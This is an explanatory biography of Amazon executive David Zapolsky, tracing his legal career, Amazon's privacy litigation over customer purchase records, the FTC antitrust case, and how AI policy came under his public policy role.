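# David Zapolsky: from prosecutor and litigator to Amazon's chief legal and public policy officer

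## Who is David Zapolsky, and what did he do before Amazon?

David Zapolsky is a lawyer and the Chief Global Affairs & Legal Officer of Amazon, the American retail and cloud computing company. His job covers legal work, public policy, government relations, compliance and regulatory affairs, in the United States and abroad, according to *David Zapolsky*, a short biography on the website of the technology trade group TechNet. Public policy work at a company means dealing with governments and lawmakers, including lobbying and taking positions on proposed laws. At Amazon, it now extends to laws on artificial intelligence. Amazon lists him as a member of its "S-team", the senior executives who run the company with chief executive Andy Jassy.

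Zapolsky began as a prosecutor in Brooklyn and practised at three private law firms before he joined Amazon in November 1999. He has spent about twenty-seven years there, compared with eleven in all his earlier jobs combined.

| Date | Post |
|---|---|
| 1985 | Bachelor's degree in music, Columbia University |
| 1988 | Law degree, University of California, Berkeley |
| 1988–1991 | Assistant district attorney, Brooklyn |
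| 1991–1994 | Associate, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, New York |
| 1994–1999 | Litigator, later partner, Bogle & Gates, Seattle |
| March–November 1999 | Partner, Dorsey & Whitney, Seattle |
| November 1999 | Joins Amazon as associate general counsel for litigation and regulatory matters |
| September 2012 | General counsel and corporate secretary (the officer who handles the formal business of the board and shareholders) |
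| 2023 | Takes charge of global public policy as well; gives up the secretary's post in January 2024 |
| February 2025 | Present title |

Amazon's *David Zapolsky, Chief Global Affairs & Legal Officer* gives the dates of his Amazon posts up to 2014, and Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Splits C-Suite General Counsel, Corporate Secretary Jobs* (2024) reported the changes of 2023 and 2024. The years in each job before Amazon and the start date of his present title come from a weaker source, Stackforce's *David Zapolsky*, a recruiting-site entry that looks like a copy of his LinkedIn profile. Its dates agree with Amazon's wherever the two overlap.

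### What a general counsel does

A general counsel is a company's chief lawyer, responsible for all of its legal work, from contracts and patents to lawsuits and inquiries by regulators. At a company of Amazon's size, the general counsel does very little of that work personally. *GC Influencers*, a profile of Zapolsky by the legal directory Chambers, put his department at 800 people. In an interview from about 2017 with ACC Docket, the magazine of the Association of Corporate Counsel, he said the secret of the job was having deputies he could rely on completely. He spent his own time on problems his teams brought him, planning with senior management, and dealing with regulators and officials who had questions about the company.

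The general counsel and the lawyers who report to him are in-house lawyers, whose only client is the company that employs them. Lawyers at an outside firm serve many clients, who typically hire them for a particular deal or dispute. Zapolsky told ACC Docket that he had felt distant from his clients in his firm years because an outside lawyer is rarely present when the business makes its decisions.

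Moving from a law firm to a company's legal department almost completely changes the daily work of a litigator, a lawyer who handles disputes in court. Zapolsky described the difference to a student editor, Landman, in *David Zapolsky '88 (Vol. 76)*, an interview the California Law Review published around 2020. A litigator at a firm may stay up at night drafting interrogatories, the written questions that one side in a lawsuit sends to the other. An in-house litigator manages many cases at once, sets the strategy for each and hires outside firms to carry it out. Zapolsky added that in-house litigation jobs are scarce, and that nobody can direct cases well without having seen a great many of them. Companies don't teach litigation either. "We're bad at training," he told students in October 2022, according to Seattle University School of Law's *Amazon GC visits Seattle U Law, emphasizes need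 for writing skills* (2022). Litigators train at firms and government offices instead, and Zapolsky had eleven years of that training.

### Music, law and the style department

He majored in music at Columbia, studying it academically rather than training as a performer, although he sang and still did when ACC Docket interviewed him. He seriously considered a career in music, which would have required a doctorate, and found the choice hard. He chose law because there were very few jobs for people with music doctorates and he did well enough on the law school admission test to get into Berkeley.

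He had also read a good deal about Robert Kennedy, who worked as a lawyer for Senate committees before he became attorney general, and he hoped to follow a similar path through public service. He joked to the magazine that he learned only at law school that new graduates do not walk into such jobs unless their name is Kennedy. But he still wanted to work in government, and he knew before he graduated that he would start as a prosecutor. He made sure to learn the law of evidence first, which covers what a court may hear and how each side may prove its case. He told Landman it was one of the better decisions he made as a student.

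Zapolsky earned his law degree, with honors, from Berkeley in 1988. In his last year he was an executive editor of the California Law Review, a student-run scholarly journal. Its articles editors chose what to publish and argued with authors about ideas. The executive editors, who half-jokingly called themselves the "style department", reworked the accepted pieces sentence by sentence so that readers could follow them. The journal was running a year behind schedule, and the editors worked late into the night in one shabby room, shouting over the dot matrix printers.

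He says working as an executive editor gave him a habit of explaining himself. He had to give the author a detailed reason for every change, which forced him to work out why a sentence failed before he edited it. He called the job probably the best thing a law student can do to become a better writer. The skill suited Amazon, which bans slide presentations from its meetings and makes decisions from six-page memos. He told an audience at Seattle University School of Law that Amazon needs lawyers who can write.

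### Brooklyn

Zapolsky became an assistant district attorney in Brooklyn in 1988, working under District Attorney Elizabeth Holtzman, whom Seattle University School of Law describes as reform-oriented. For most of his time in that job, he prosecuted sex crimes, child abuse and domestic violence.

He wanted a change from the law review, and the prosecutor's job involved little research or writing, he told Landman. A prosecutor needed to know only a small body of law, and the interesting legal questions were mostly about evidence. Nearly all the effort went into the facts: investigating a case, deciding how to bring it, and trying it before a jury. By the time he left, he had tried about two dozen jury cases. If Stackforce's dates are right, and he spent two years and nine months in the office, he averaged about one jury trial every six weeks, a pace that few lawyers at large commercial firms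 come near.

Cases of this kind are hard to present because the witness may be a child, the injury is intimate, and the jury is likely to be upset. One of Zapolsky's colleagues, a dramatic man, had a natural ability to respond to the emotion in the courtroom and use it. Zapolsky found early on that he could not do the same without seeming false. He adopted what he called "more of a Mr. Science personality", which was much less emotional, and laid out the facts and evidence for the jury to draw the conclusion. He told Landman that trial lawyers persuade by projecting their own character, and that jurors and judges do not believe an imitation of someone else's.

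The official biographies confirm the job and the types of case. Zapolsky is the only source for the number of trials and the description of his manner. He gave this account about thirty years later and did not say how many of the trials he won.

As a prosecutor in Brooklyn, Zapolsky learned to juggle many cases at once, a skill he has used as general counsel, according to Drexel University's *Kline Law's Center for Law and Transformational Technology Launches with Q&A* (2021), a report of a talk he gave that November.

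### Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz

In 1991 Zapolsky became an associate, a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner, at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, a New York firm that serves large corporations. He worked on securities litigation, which concerns alleged breaches of the laws on stocks, bonds and other investments. He also did white-collar defence, representing people and companies whom the authorities suspected of financial crime, although three years earlier he had been learning to build criminal cases as a prosecutor.

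The daily work was also nearly the opposite of what he had been doing. Most of it was research and writing, which he had barely done since law school, and he told Landman that in some ways he was starting from scratch. He had to polish his writing again and learn how lawyers handle a giant case, as opposed to a trial that one prosecutor can keep in his head. He also had to learn about business, because some cases required him to interview senior people at Wall Street firms about dealings he knew nothing about. He compared the experience to a graduate course in how companies and financial markets work.

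Zapolsky's one advantage was that he had already questioned witnesses in front of a jury in two dozen trials. Junior lawyers at large firms may wait years for the chance to do so once. With that experience, depositions came fairly easily to him. In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath before a civil trial, and the answers often decide whether the case settles and for how much.

### Credibility

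When ACC Docket asked Zapolsky what he had learned in his first job that he still applied, he said both Brooklyn and Wachtell had taught him that a lawyer's personal credibility is "incredibly important to your ability to be effective", whatever the client or side of the lawsuit. He thought this especially true in criminal and regulatory matters, where a lawyer who has lost his credibility can no longer represent anyone effectively. He credited older colleagues in both places, who never put themselves in a position where somebody could doubt their word.

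He did not explain his reasoning, but it is easy to infer. Judges, prosecutors and regulators cannot check everything a company's lawyer tells them about what happened and which documents exist, so they have to decide how far to trust the lawyer. They will also meet the same lawyer again. If the lawyer shades the truth to win a point in one case, officials will test every statement in the next, which hurts a later client who had no part in it. Seen this way, credibility belongs to the lawyer rather than the client, and no single client's interest justifies damaging it. The Mr. Science manner fits the same idea, since a lawyer who sticks to the evidence has less to retract.

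This is Zapolsky's own account, and it flatters him. He gave it to a magazine for in-house lawyers when he had been Amazon's general counsel for about five years and dealing with regulators was part of his job. He gave no example of a time when keeping his credibility had put him or a client at a disadvantage. The account is good evidence of the standard he sets for himself, but the people he has dealt with on the opposing side would have to judge whether he has met it.

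### Seattle

In 1994 he left Wachtell and moved across the country. He and his wife had just had a son, and he wanted more time with him than a New York practice allowed. He joined Bogle & Gates, which he has described to one interviewer as a large firm and to another as a mid-sized regional one. Matassa Flores (1999) reported in *Bogle & Gates Law Firm To Close In March* that it had 200 lawyers in six offices, more than 125 of them in litigation. Both descriptions are fair, because this size made it the fourth-largest law firm in Seattle but small compared with national firms.

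The firm was founded in 1891 and grew by serving shipping clients. By the 1990s it was known for big cases and for what The Seattle Times' *Attorneys Glean Lessons From Bogle & Gates' Demise* (1999) called "bare-knuckle litigation tactics". It represented Exxon Shipping in the Exxon Valdez oil spill litigation and defeated $300 million in claims against International Paper over its timber management. Zapolsky has not said that he worked on either case. He was a general litigator who handled securities, white-collar and complex commercial cases, and he rose to partner.

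Then the firm collapsed within weeks. In January 1999 Dorsey & Whitney, a Minneapolis firm with only four lawyers in Seattle, hired away eight partners from Bogle & Gates's business side. The two firms then discussed a merger, but the talks failed. Bogle's chairman, James Tune, drew up a plan to keep the firm open by laying off staff and sharply cutting partners' incomes, but on February 4 the 94 partners voted by a wide margin to dissolve it. The firm's chief executive insisted that its finances were sound. Tune told The Seattle Times that the departures should not rationally have led to the dissolution, and that the remaining partners had simply lost confidence.

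On March 2, Dorsey & Whitney took on another fifty Bogle & Gates lawyers, according to *Dorsey Expands Seattle Office* (Fryer, 1999). Fryer does not name Zapolsky, but the month matches the one Stackforce gives for his move. He joined as a partner and has called the firm very generous to him. Still, it was an odd fit for a litigator, since the firm planned to focus its Seattle office on finance and emerging companies.

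Zapolsky draws career advice from these years. He says he twice chose the job that interested him over one that would have paid more or looked better on a résumé, first when he became a prosecutor and again when he gave up Wachtell for Seattle. His theory is that people do their best work where they are happy, and that others then remember and recommend them. He gave versions of this advice to Landman, at Drexel and at Seattle University. The choices worked out very well for him, and he also attributes what came next to "total and complete luck". By 1999 he was already thinking of going in-house and had talked at length with other companies. About six months after he joined Dorsey & Whitney, Amazon's new general counsel, who was married to a former Bogle & Gates colleague of his, asked him to handle the company's lawsuits.

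## What did he do as Amazon's litigator and then its general counsel?

Michelle Wilson was the general counsel who called Zapolsky in 1999. She had come from Perkins Coie, a rival Seattle law firm, and Amazon had first hired her to work on finance and acquisitions, according to GeekWire. When Zapolsky asked how big the litigation group was, she told him he would be its only member. He started that November in a legal department of about 15 people and found a pile of case files on his office floor. He told ACC Docket that nobody else at the company was responsible for them, which he found "incredibly empowering". He first worked out what each case was about and talked to the employees involved.

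Wilson wanted him to cover lawsuits, dealings with regulators, privacy, copyright, and labor and employment law. A 2020 conference biography adds consumer protection, competition law and securities regulation. His years as a prosecutor and commercial litigator had prepared him for some of this, but evidently not for employment law. He spent what he called a very painful eight months before he could hire a specialist "who knew what they were doing". The group grew as Amazon did. He says his job description hardly changed over the next twelve years and mostly got bigger, and he told Landman that in some ways he has had a boring career.

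Zapolsky joined Amazon in 1999 and became a vice president in April 2002, according to the biography on Amazon's website. He kept running the same litigation and regulatory work after the promotion. Some company records date his service from the promotion. One is Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2013), its annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, where his entry begins with his appointment as vice president and associate general counsel. The Commission's rules require only five years of an executive's career, so Amazon did not need to go back to 1999.

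Amazon was sometimes the plaintiff. In 2003 it filed lawsuits over marketing e-mails that falsely named Amazon as the sender, a practice known as spoofing. "Spoofing is forgery," Zapolsky said in an Amazon press release, and he promised to pursue the senders as far as the law allowed. One company, Cyebye.com, agreed in principle to pay damages and to stop using Amazon's name in its e-mails without permission.

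His best-documented cases from these years are two in which a government wanted to know who had bought what from Amazon.

### The book buyers

In August 2006 a federal grand jury in Wisconsin subpoenaed Amazon's records on Robert D'Angelo, a city official it was investigating for fraud and tax evasion. D'Angelo had sold about 24,000 used books through Amazon in four years. Prosecutors wanted the identities of the thousands of people who had bought from him, so that some of them could testify that the sales took place.

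Amazon handed over most of its records but would not name the buyers. Prosecutors cut their request to 120 names, 30 for each year, and planned to have FBI and tax agents contact those buyers. Amazon still refused and asked the court to quash, or cancel, that part of the subpoena.

Nobody suspected the buyers of anything, and the prosecutors had no interest in what they read. But Amazon's record of each sale listed both the buyer's name and the title, so identifying the witnesses would also let the government see what they had bought. Amazon argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech includes a reader's right to keep those choices private. Prosecutors answered that the Supreme Court had never recognized such a right against a grand jury.

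Magistrate Judge Stephen Crocker of the federal court in western Wisconsin held in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena to Amazon.com Dated August 7, 2006* (2007) that the buyers had a First Amendment right and that prosecutors therefore had to show a real need for the names. He found that they had shown one and declined to quash the subpoena, but he ordered Amazon to write to a selection of the buyers, enclosing a letter from the prosecutors, and ask for volunteers. Anyone who did not reply would stay anonymous. Crocker trusted the prosecutors' motives but worried that customers who heard that federal agents had obtained a list of book buyers might stop buying books online, whether or not their fears were justified.

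The letters proved unnecessary. Prosecutors found the customer information they needed on a computer they had already seized from D'Angelo, and they withdrew the subpoena, as CBS News reported in *Judge: Gov't Can't ID Online Book Buyers*. Crocker scolded them for not looking there before "baring [their] teeth" at Amazon. He unsealed the documents against the prosecutors' wishes in November 2007, after the grand jury had indicted D'Angelo.

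Zapolsky then told the technology site News.com how Amazon handled such requests, in *Q&A: Amazon lawyer on feds' subpoena for 24,000 customer records* (2007). Nine times out of ten, he said, when Amazon explained why a request for customers' reading or viewing choices troubled it, investigators would withdraw or change the request. An investigator looking into credit card fraud, for instance, might need only the transaction amounts. If Amazon and the government could not agree, Amazon asked a judge to decide, because it did not want to make that judgment itself where there was any doubt. It had gone to court over this only a few times, and Crocker's was the first public decision to result.

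He called the decision significant because a federal court had applied to a federal grand jury a protection that earlier judges had developed in cases about bookshops. That is a fair reading of the law, but Amazon's victory was smaller than it sounds. News.com introduced the interview by saying that the court had rejected requests for 24,000 customer records, but prosecutors had already cut their request to 120 names, and they passed the test that Zapolsky was praising. Amazon won each customer the right not to take part in the investigation. Because of the computer, nobody learned how many would have volunteered.

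### Fifty million purchases

The second dispute grew out of a long disagreement between North Carolina and Amazon over whether the company had to collect the state's sales tax. Between August 2003 and February 2010, Amazon made nearly 50 million sales to residents, apparently without collecting the tax. In December 2009, as part of an audit, the state's Department of Revenue asked for "all information for all sales" to North Carolina addresses in that period.

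Amazon sent order numbers, cities, counties, postal codes and the product code of every item, but no names or street addresses. Anyone can find out which book or film a product code stands for by typing it into Amazon's search bar. In March 2010 the state demanded the names and addresses too, and threatened to issue a summons if Amazon refused. With both sets of data, officials could have looked up which books and films every Amazon customer in North Carolina had bought. Amazon sued in federal court in Seattle that April.

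Zapolsky made the company's case in a sworn statement, the *Declaration of David A. Zapolsky* (2010). He pointed out that a customer in a shop can pay cash and leave no trace, but an online purchase generally leaves an electronic record that includes the title. He then listed some of what anonymous customers in North Carolina had bought, including guides to bipolar disorder, alcoholism, infertility, winning a divorce and coming out as gay, and films such as *Brokeback Mountain*. He needed little further argument, since any reader could imagine a neighbor's name beside each title. He had used the same "Mr. Science" method on Brooklyn juries.

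By his account, state officials said they did not need the titles and offered to exchange the disks for less specific data. But they would not rule out asking for such information again, and when Amazon's lawyers asked for a binding commitment on customers' names, the answer was "clearly no".

In October 2010 Judge Marsha Pechman ruled for Amazon without a trial in *Amazon.com LLC v. Lay*. The state had admitted that it had no use for the titles, yet it kept them while asking for the names, and Pechman found no compelling need for both. She held that the request violated the First Amendment and a federal law on the privacy of video purchases, and she cited Crocker's decision in support. She used Zapolsky's declaration to help establish what data the state already held. Her evidence that customers were afraid came from customers themselves, seven of whom had joined the case with lawyers from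 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

The case ended in a settlement, described in the ACLU of Washington's *North Carolina Department of Revenue Will Stop Requesting Purchase Titles*. Whenever the department asks an online seller of books, music or films for customers' names, it must say that it is not asking for the titles they bought. The state may still identify Amazon's customers, as long as it cannot find out what they read. Amazon had sought more, asking the court to declare the demand for names and addresses itself unlawful.

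Amazon looks worse in this case than in the Wisconsin one. The privacy danger arose partly because it had sent the state its exact product codes. Pechman noted that since 2008 Amazon had also used a five-digit tax code with broad categories such as "general books" and "candy", which would have revealed much less. The company also had money at stake. According to a letter attached to Zapolsky's declaration, the state wanted names partly to collect use tax, which residents owe on purchases when the seller has not charged sales tax. Customers who received such bills might have found Amazon's prices less attractive. This does not weaken the constitutional argument, which the customers made for themselves, but it helps explain why Amazon was willing to sue a state. Pechman added that her ruling did not give the company "a free pass" from any valid tax law.

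Zapolsky has since stated the commercial reason for protecting customers' data. He told an audience at Drexel University in 2021 that privacy was an "existential risk" because customers might lose trust in the company after a breach.

### Taking over from Wilson

Wilson gave up the general counsel's job in September 2012. Five years later, Zapolsky told ACC Docket that she had said she was going to retire and wanted him to succeed her. But in 2012 an Amazon official told GeekWire that she was taking parental leave and would probably return in a different role. Her plans may have changed, or Zapolsky may have shortened the story.

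Zapolsky loved litigation and had never been very interested in Wilson's job, he said, but she told him he would be fine and not to worry. He took a weekend to think. He told the audience at Drexel University that he then realized a lawyer does not turn down such an offer from his boss, particularly when the chief executive and the board support it. He accepted "with some trepidation".

As a litigator, Zapolsky had gone, as he put it, "where the fires are", and had seen only parts of the legal department. As general counsel, he dealt regularly with all of it, including areas of law he had never practised. He left his old group to a successor whom he called fantastic. Amazon did not make him a senior vice president until May 2014. The annual report for 2012 lists him as a vice president, while the other executives on the list, apart from the chief executive and the chief accountant, were all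 senior vice presidents.

### Lawyers in the room

Amazon's legal department fit in a few offices when Zapolsky joined. By about 2017 he oversaw many hundreds of lawyers, contract managers and paralegals in 15 countries. Large legal departments tend to add layers of approval between a junior lawyer's advice and the manager who asked for it. Zapolsky says he has tried to avoid this. He told ACC Docket that he wanted every lawyer to work as closely as possible with the business, give advice "off the cuff" and make judgments quickly, without internal box-checking.

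Zapolsky wanted lawyers who could answer on the spot, which took experience, so Amazon did not hire straight from law school. He told Landman that he looked for people seasoned enough to exercise independent judgment, and he encouraged them to move between specialties and countries. They also had to know the business, so they attended the meetings where managers planned new products, and the managers expected their opinions on more than the law. He spoke of lawyers "co-owning" the business with the people they advised. He said managers often invited lawyers to take management jobs, but few left the legal department because they could do both kinds of work there. If an outside lawyer was giving Amazon very valuable strategic advice, he preferred to hire that person.

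Involving lawyers early suits a company in a hurry because they can suggest small changes while engineers are still designing a product. If they first see it the week before launch, they can only approve it or stop it. On privacy, for example, Zapolsky wanted lawyers closely involved in decisions about how Amazon used customers' information and what it led customers to expect. He thought they could do little about data security beyond helping the company set up sound processes.

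It also carries risks, which he did not discuss in the interview. A lawyer who helped to shape a product may find it harder to tell colleagues that it breaks the law. Quick advice gets less checking, and a mistake can spread before anyone senior hears of it. American courts generally protect the confidentiality of legal advice but not of business advice, so a company whose lawyers give both in the same meeting may later have to argue about which advice was legal. Zapolsky relied on good hiring and capable deputies to control such risks. He described teaching newcomers the department's culture and its way of practising law as one of his biggest challenges, which makes sense because he was asking them to work without many of the usual checks.

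Zapolsky's example of the department at its best was the purchase of the grocery chain Whole Foods. Amazon announced the $13.7 billion deal in June 2017 and completed it that August, which he called record time for a deal of that size. He credited Amazon's acquisitions team and Whole Foods' lawyers for communicating openly and working well together. Lawyers who must refer every point upwards cannot negotiate at that pace, so the deal fits his account of how the department worked. But it is a single example, and he chose it himself. Speed also matters most in an acquisition, where both companies want to finish, so a department could handle one very well and still give poor advice when the right answer is to wait.

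In 2013 Zapolsky founded Amazon's pro bono programme, also known as the Amazon Justice League, through which the company's lawyers do free legal work for people and causes that need it. Its volunteers have helped Seattle residents with legal problems and families with adoption applications, and they supported a legal challenge to President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries, according to Chambers. Amazon's list of media coverage includes a December 2025 CBS report on how its lawyers helped to exonerate a man who had spent 14 years in prison.

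### The antitrust suit

At Drexel in 2021, Zapolsky listed antitrust law among the five biggest legal challenges that technology companies would face in the next decade. He said he had been thinking about it since 2000. He had already briefly defended Amazon in 2017, when ACC Docket's interviewer remarked that some people thought the company was "taking over" retail. Zapolsky disagreed, saying that all online shopping made up only 9.1 percent of American retail sales, that Amazon had just a portion of that, and that Walmart was many times larger.

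The strength of the answer depends on the market he chose. In a monopoly case, a court usually has to decide which sellers compete with one another before it can measure anyone's share. Amazon has a modest share of a market that includes every supermarket and car dealer in the country, and a far larger share of one limited to online shopping. Market shares also do not determine whether a particular rule that Amazon imposes on its sellers is lawful.

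Those rules are now the subject of a federal lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American antitrust and consumer protection law, sued Amazon on September 26, 2023, the year Zapolsky also took charge of public policy. The attorneys general of 18 states and Puerto Rico have joined the case. They object to how Amazon treats independent sellers who charge less on other websites. According to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), the FTC says Amazon's contracts expressly forbade such discounts until 2019. The FTC also says that since 2015 Amazon has removed a seller's offer from the "Buy Box", the panel on a product page with the main purchase button, if it finds the same product at a lower price elsewhere. A seller who loses the Buy Box can expect to lose sales.

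Suppose a seller pays lower fees on another site and would like to charge less there. If the seller would lose the Buy Box on Amazon by doing so, the safer choice is to raise the price on the other site. Shoppers then pay more even if they never use Amazon, and a rival site cannot win customers by charging sellers lower fees. The FTC and the states put the cost to American consumers at more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says its pricing rules protect customer trust. That explanation is plausible, since a shopper who buys what Amazon features and then finds it cheaper elsewhere may well feel cheated, but a rule can protect trust and still raise prices. Both practices the FTC describes overlap with Zapolsky's years as general counsel, and he is now responsible for the company's defense of them.

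Judge John H. Chun is due to hear the case in Seattle from March 29, 2027, without a jury, so he will decide the facts as well as the law. On November 25, 2026, the two sides answered each other's last major pretrial requests, which will help determine which claims and expert witnesses he hears. Their replies are due on December 23. The trial date may change. Amazon faces another trial in California, where a state judge has called the planned January start unrealistic, and Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reported that Amazon and the FTC disagreed about whether the federal case could still begin in March.

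## How did public policy, and with it AI, become part of his job?

Four months before the FTC sued, Zapolsky took over the former job of Jay Carney, President Obama's press secretary from 2011 to 2014. Carney joined Amazon in 2015 and ran its public policy and public relations, reporting to the chief executive. He resigned in mid-2022 to become Airbnb's head of policy that September, as CBS News' *Jay Carney, Amazon's top policy executive, leaves for Airbnb* reported.

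Andy Jassy, who had been chief executive for about a year, told staff in an e-mail seen by The Information that he was looking for a new senior policy executive. Two former members of Carney's group told the publication that the search would focus on people outside Amazon and that the new executive would not also run communications. The job would be to set the company's goals on antitrust, labor and transportation. Amazon had recently suffered public defeats, including the collapse of its plan for a second headquarters in New York and a union's victory at a Staten Island warehouse.

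In May 2023 the job went to Zapolsky, an insider. Neither Amazon nor the press appears to have explained why. The outside search may have failed, or Jassy may have decided he already had the right person. Zapolsky had handled antitrust and employment law for Amazon since 1999, and the FTC was about to sue the company. An outsider would have needed his advice on almost anything Amazon said about competition. He has also taught seminars in technology law and public policy at three law schools, including Berkeley, according to a biography on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's website.

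### Three changes of title

According to Amazon's annual report for 2025, Zapolsky became Senior Vice President, Global Public Policy and General Counsel in May 2023. He stepped down as corporate secretary in January 2024, after more than eleven years, and became Chief Global Affairs & Legal Officer in February 2025.

The new secretary was Mark Hoffman, who had worked at Amazon since 2010 and had earlier led the corporate governance practice at the law firm DLA Piper. A person briefed on the change told Bloomberg Law that it was meant to reduce Zapolsky's workload after he took on public policy. Another reason was that Hoffman had inherited responsibility for acquisitions and corporate securities from Michael Deal, a lawyer who moved to Amazon's media businesses in 2023, and those duties overlap with a secretary's work. Neither Hoffman nor Zapolsky commented, so the claim about Zapolsky's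 workload rests on one unnamed source, but it is easy to believe.

The 2025 change looks like a new name for the same job. The biography that Amazon attaches to his articles says he served "more than 23 years" at the company before assuming his current position. Counting from November 1999, that points to 2023, when he took on public policy, rather than February 2025, when he had been there for more than 25 years. The new title dropped "general counsel", although Bloomberg Law still called him that in April 2026.

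He appears to still hold the post as of December 2026. Amazon quoted him under his current title when it announced a satellite internet service in South Africa, which Imray (2026), *Musk says he's blocked from South Africa because he's white*, dates to July 15, 2026. In November, Amazon's policy page still promoted an article by its "Chief Global Affairs Officer", without naming him.

His reported pay fell from $25.7 million in 2024 to $372,000 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Chief Legal Officer Pay Dips Without Biannual Stock Award* (2026), because Amazon grants its executives stock every two years and 2025 was an off year. Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) explains that executives come to own the shares over a long period, so he did not receive all of the 2024 sum at once.

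### What he runs and what he does not

A single new law can involve Zapolsky's public policy, legal and compliance staff. If a legislature proposed new limits on how Amazon treats independent sellers, his policy staff would try to change the bill. If it passed, his lawyers would work out what it meant and perhaps challenge it in court, and his compliance staff would make sure the business obeyed it.

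Putting one executive in charge of all this lets the people who will have to apply a law tell the lobbyists which clauses would cause trouble, and it makes the company less likely to tell a legislature one thing and a judge another. The drawback is that the same person has to give the company frank advice about what the law requires and also argue for what the company would like it to require. That executive may spend a year telling legislators that a rule is unworkable and then have to tell colleagues to comply with it.

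Zapolsky took over only part of Carney's job. Communications stayed separate, as The Information's sources had predicted. According to Amazon's list of its senior leadership team, the main duties that bear on AI are divided as follows.

| Executive | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| David Zapolsky | Global affairs and law |
| Drew Herdener | Communications and corporate responsibility |
| Steve Schmidt | Security |
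| Peter DeSantis | Foundational AI models, custom chips and quantum computing |
| Swami Sivasubramanian | Agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence |
| Matt Garman | AWS, the cloud business that sells access to AI models |

Schmidt's duties include data protection as well as cybersecurity, according to a passage from Amazon's annual report reprinted in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. That fits Zapolsky's earlier view that lawyers could contribute little to data security.

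The technical executives develop the AI systems. If Zapolsky promises a government that Amazon will test its models in a certain way, their engineers have to do the testing, and he depends on them to tell him whether the promise is realistic. He does have high formal rank, as one of only seven executive officers named in Amazon's annual report. Garman is also named, but DeSantis, Sivasubramanian, Schmidt and Herdener are not.

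### Policy work outside AI

Much of Amazon's policy work is unrelated to AI. On its policy page, the company takes positions on corporate tax and counterfeit goods, and supports a higher federal minimum wage and a path to citizenship for "Dreamers", immigrants who came to the United States as children without legal status. Zapolsky's articles and appearances show which of these subjects he takes up personally.

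Before his title changed in 2025, Zapolsky visited Australia and met Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and Gina Cass-Gottlieb, who chairs the country's competition regulator. He told Capital Brief, in *Amazon's top lawyer warns against sweeping tech regulation*, that the broad rules other countries had adopted for large technology companies were "new and untested". He was objecting to ex-ante regulation, which tells companies in advance what they may not do. Under ordinary competition law, a regulator usually has to challenge a particular practice after a company adopts it. Zapolsky said Australia had a chance to wait and learn how the new approach affected innovation, investment and growth elsewhere.

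This is a reasonable argument for a medium-sized economy, which can learn from the mistakes of larger ones. But if the practices do harm sellers and shoppers, the harm continues while Australia waits, and Amazon keeps the benefit. Suing companies one practice at a time is also slow. The FTC's case against Amazon will have taken at least three and a half years to reach trial.

He has written about the European Union's single market, which lets goods, services, people and money move freely between member countries. Amazon lists an article of his on the subject from March 2024, one on Europe's competitiveness from that October and one on small businesses from May 2025. Amazon has a direct interest in the single market because it earns fees from independent sellers, and the easier it is for a Polish shop to sell to a customer in Spain, the more both are likely to use Amazon. The company says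 small and medium-sized European businesses made more than €15 billion in export sales through its stores in 2024.

His work on Australia and Europe probably serves the same commercial aim. A company that operates in many countries saves money when it has fewer sets of rules to follow, whether because European countries align theirs or because Australia doesn't add its own.

Some of the work is local. In January 2026 he wrote an article for The Seattle Times arguing that Washington State must make it easier to build homes. Amazon had committed $100 million to affordable housing in Bellevue, near Seattle, in February 2025.

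Zapolsky's job also includes helping Amazon enter new markets, and the South African announcement in July 2026 was part of that work. Amazon Leo, the company's satellite internet business, will work there with Herotel, a local provider with more than 350,000 customers in over 550 towns. Satellite companies generally need permission from each country they serve, which may be why Amazon's chief of global affairs, rather than an engineer, spoke for the project. Elon Musk, whose company Starlink is Leo's main rival, says South Africa has kept him out because he is white.

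### How AI came with the job

Amazon's policy staff were working on AI laws well before Zapolsky became their head. *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession* (Legum and Crosby, 2026) cites a 2021 Reuters investigation, based on internal Amazon documents, which found that Carney's mission had included "defeating restrictions on artificial intelligence and biometric technologies". Biometric technologies identify people by their faces, voices or fingerprints. One memo warned that such restrictions could slow the growth of devices that use Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant.

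A bill in Washington State shows how the team worked. Legislators wanted to regulate companies' use of biometric data, including voice recordings. Lobbyists for Amazon and other firms persuaded them to adopt alternative wording, often verbatim, and the final law exempted voice recordings. Amazon noted in an internal document that the law would have "little, if any" direct effect on its practices. Legum and Crosby are harsh critics of Carney, but the quotations from Amazon's documents come from Reuters.

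Carney had also enlarged the lobbying operation, from 62 registered lobbyists in 27 states in 2014 to at least 180 in 44 states by 2020. Zapolsky inherited roughly this organization. In court, he had fought to stop governments from learning what Amazon's customers bought, but the policy team had fought laws that would have limited what Amazon itself could do with customers' data. The company now says it supports a strong federal privacy law and, until Congress passes one, "well-crafted" state laws, a qualifier that leaves it free to oppose any particular bill.

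But AI was a fairly small part of the job when Carney left. It was not among the three priorities that The Information reported in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, before Amazon had filled the post, and governments quickly became much more interested in regulating AI. A 2023 leadership roster in GeekWire shows that Zapolsky had gained "Global Public Policy" in his title since late 2022. Over the same period, Rohit Prasad, formerly Alexa's head scientist, had become head scientist for artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical kind of AI that could match people at most mental tasks.

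Two months after Zapolsky took over public policy, Amazon and six other companies agreed to voluntary commitments on AI with the White House. The timing seems coincidental, since Jassy had started looking for a policy chief before ChatGPT was released.

Amazon's descriptions of Zapolsky's job do not mention AI, but there is good reason to infer that he became responsible for AI regulation in May 2023. The policy team already handled the subject under Carney, and Zapolsky has since spoken about it for Amazon repeatedly. He appeared at a Semafor event on responsible AI in May 2024, and Amazon published his article on AI and satellite internet for the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. At a summit in India in February 2026, he told Srivastav (2026) how Amazon was responding to new AI rules, in an interview reported in *India uniquely positioned to see benefits of AI*. The first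 of these came a year after he took the job, so they are better evidence of what he does now than of what Jassy asked him to do in 2023.

In September 2026 the investment firm SV Angel hired Carney to run Project Blueprint, which aims to shape national AI policy and repair relations between the industry and Democrats who want stricter rules.

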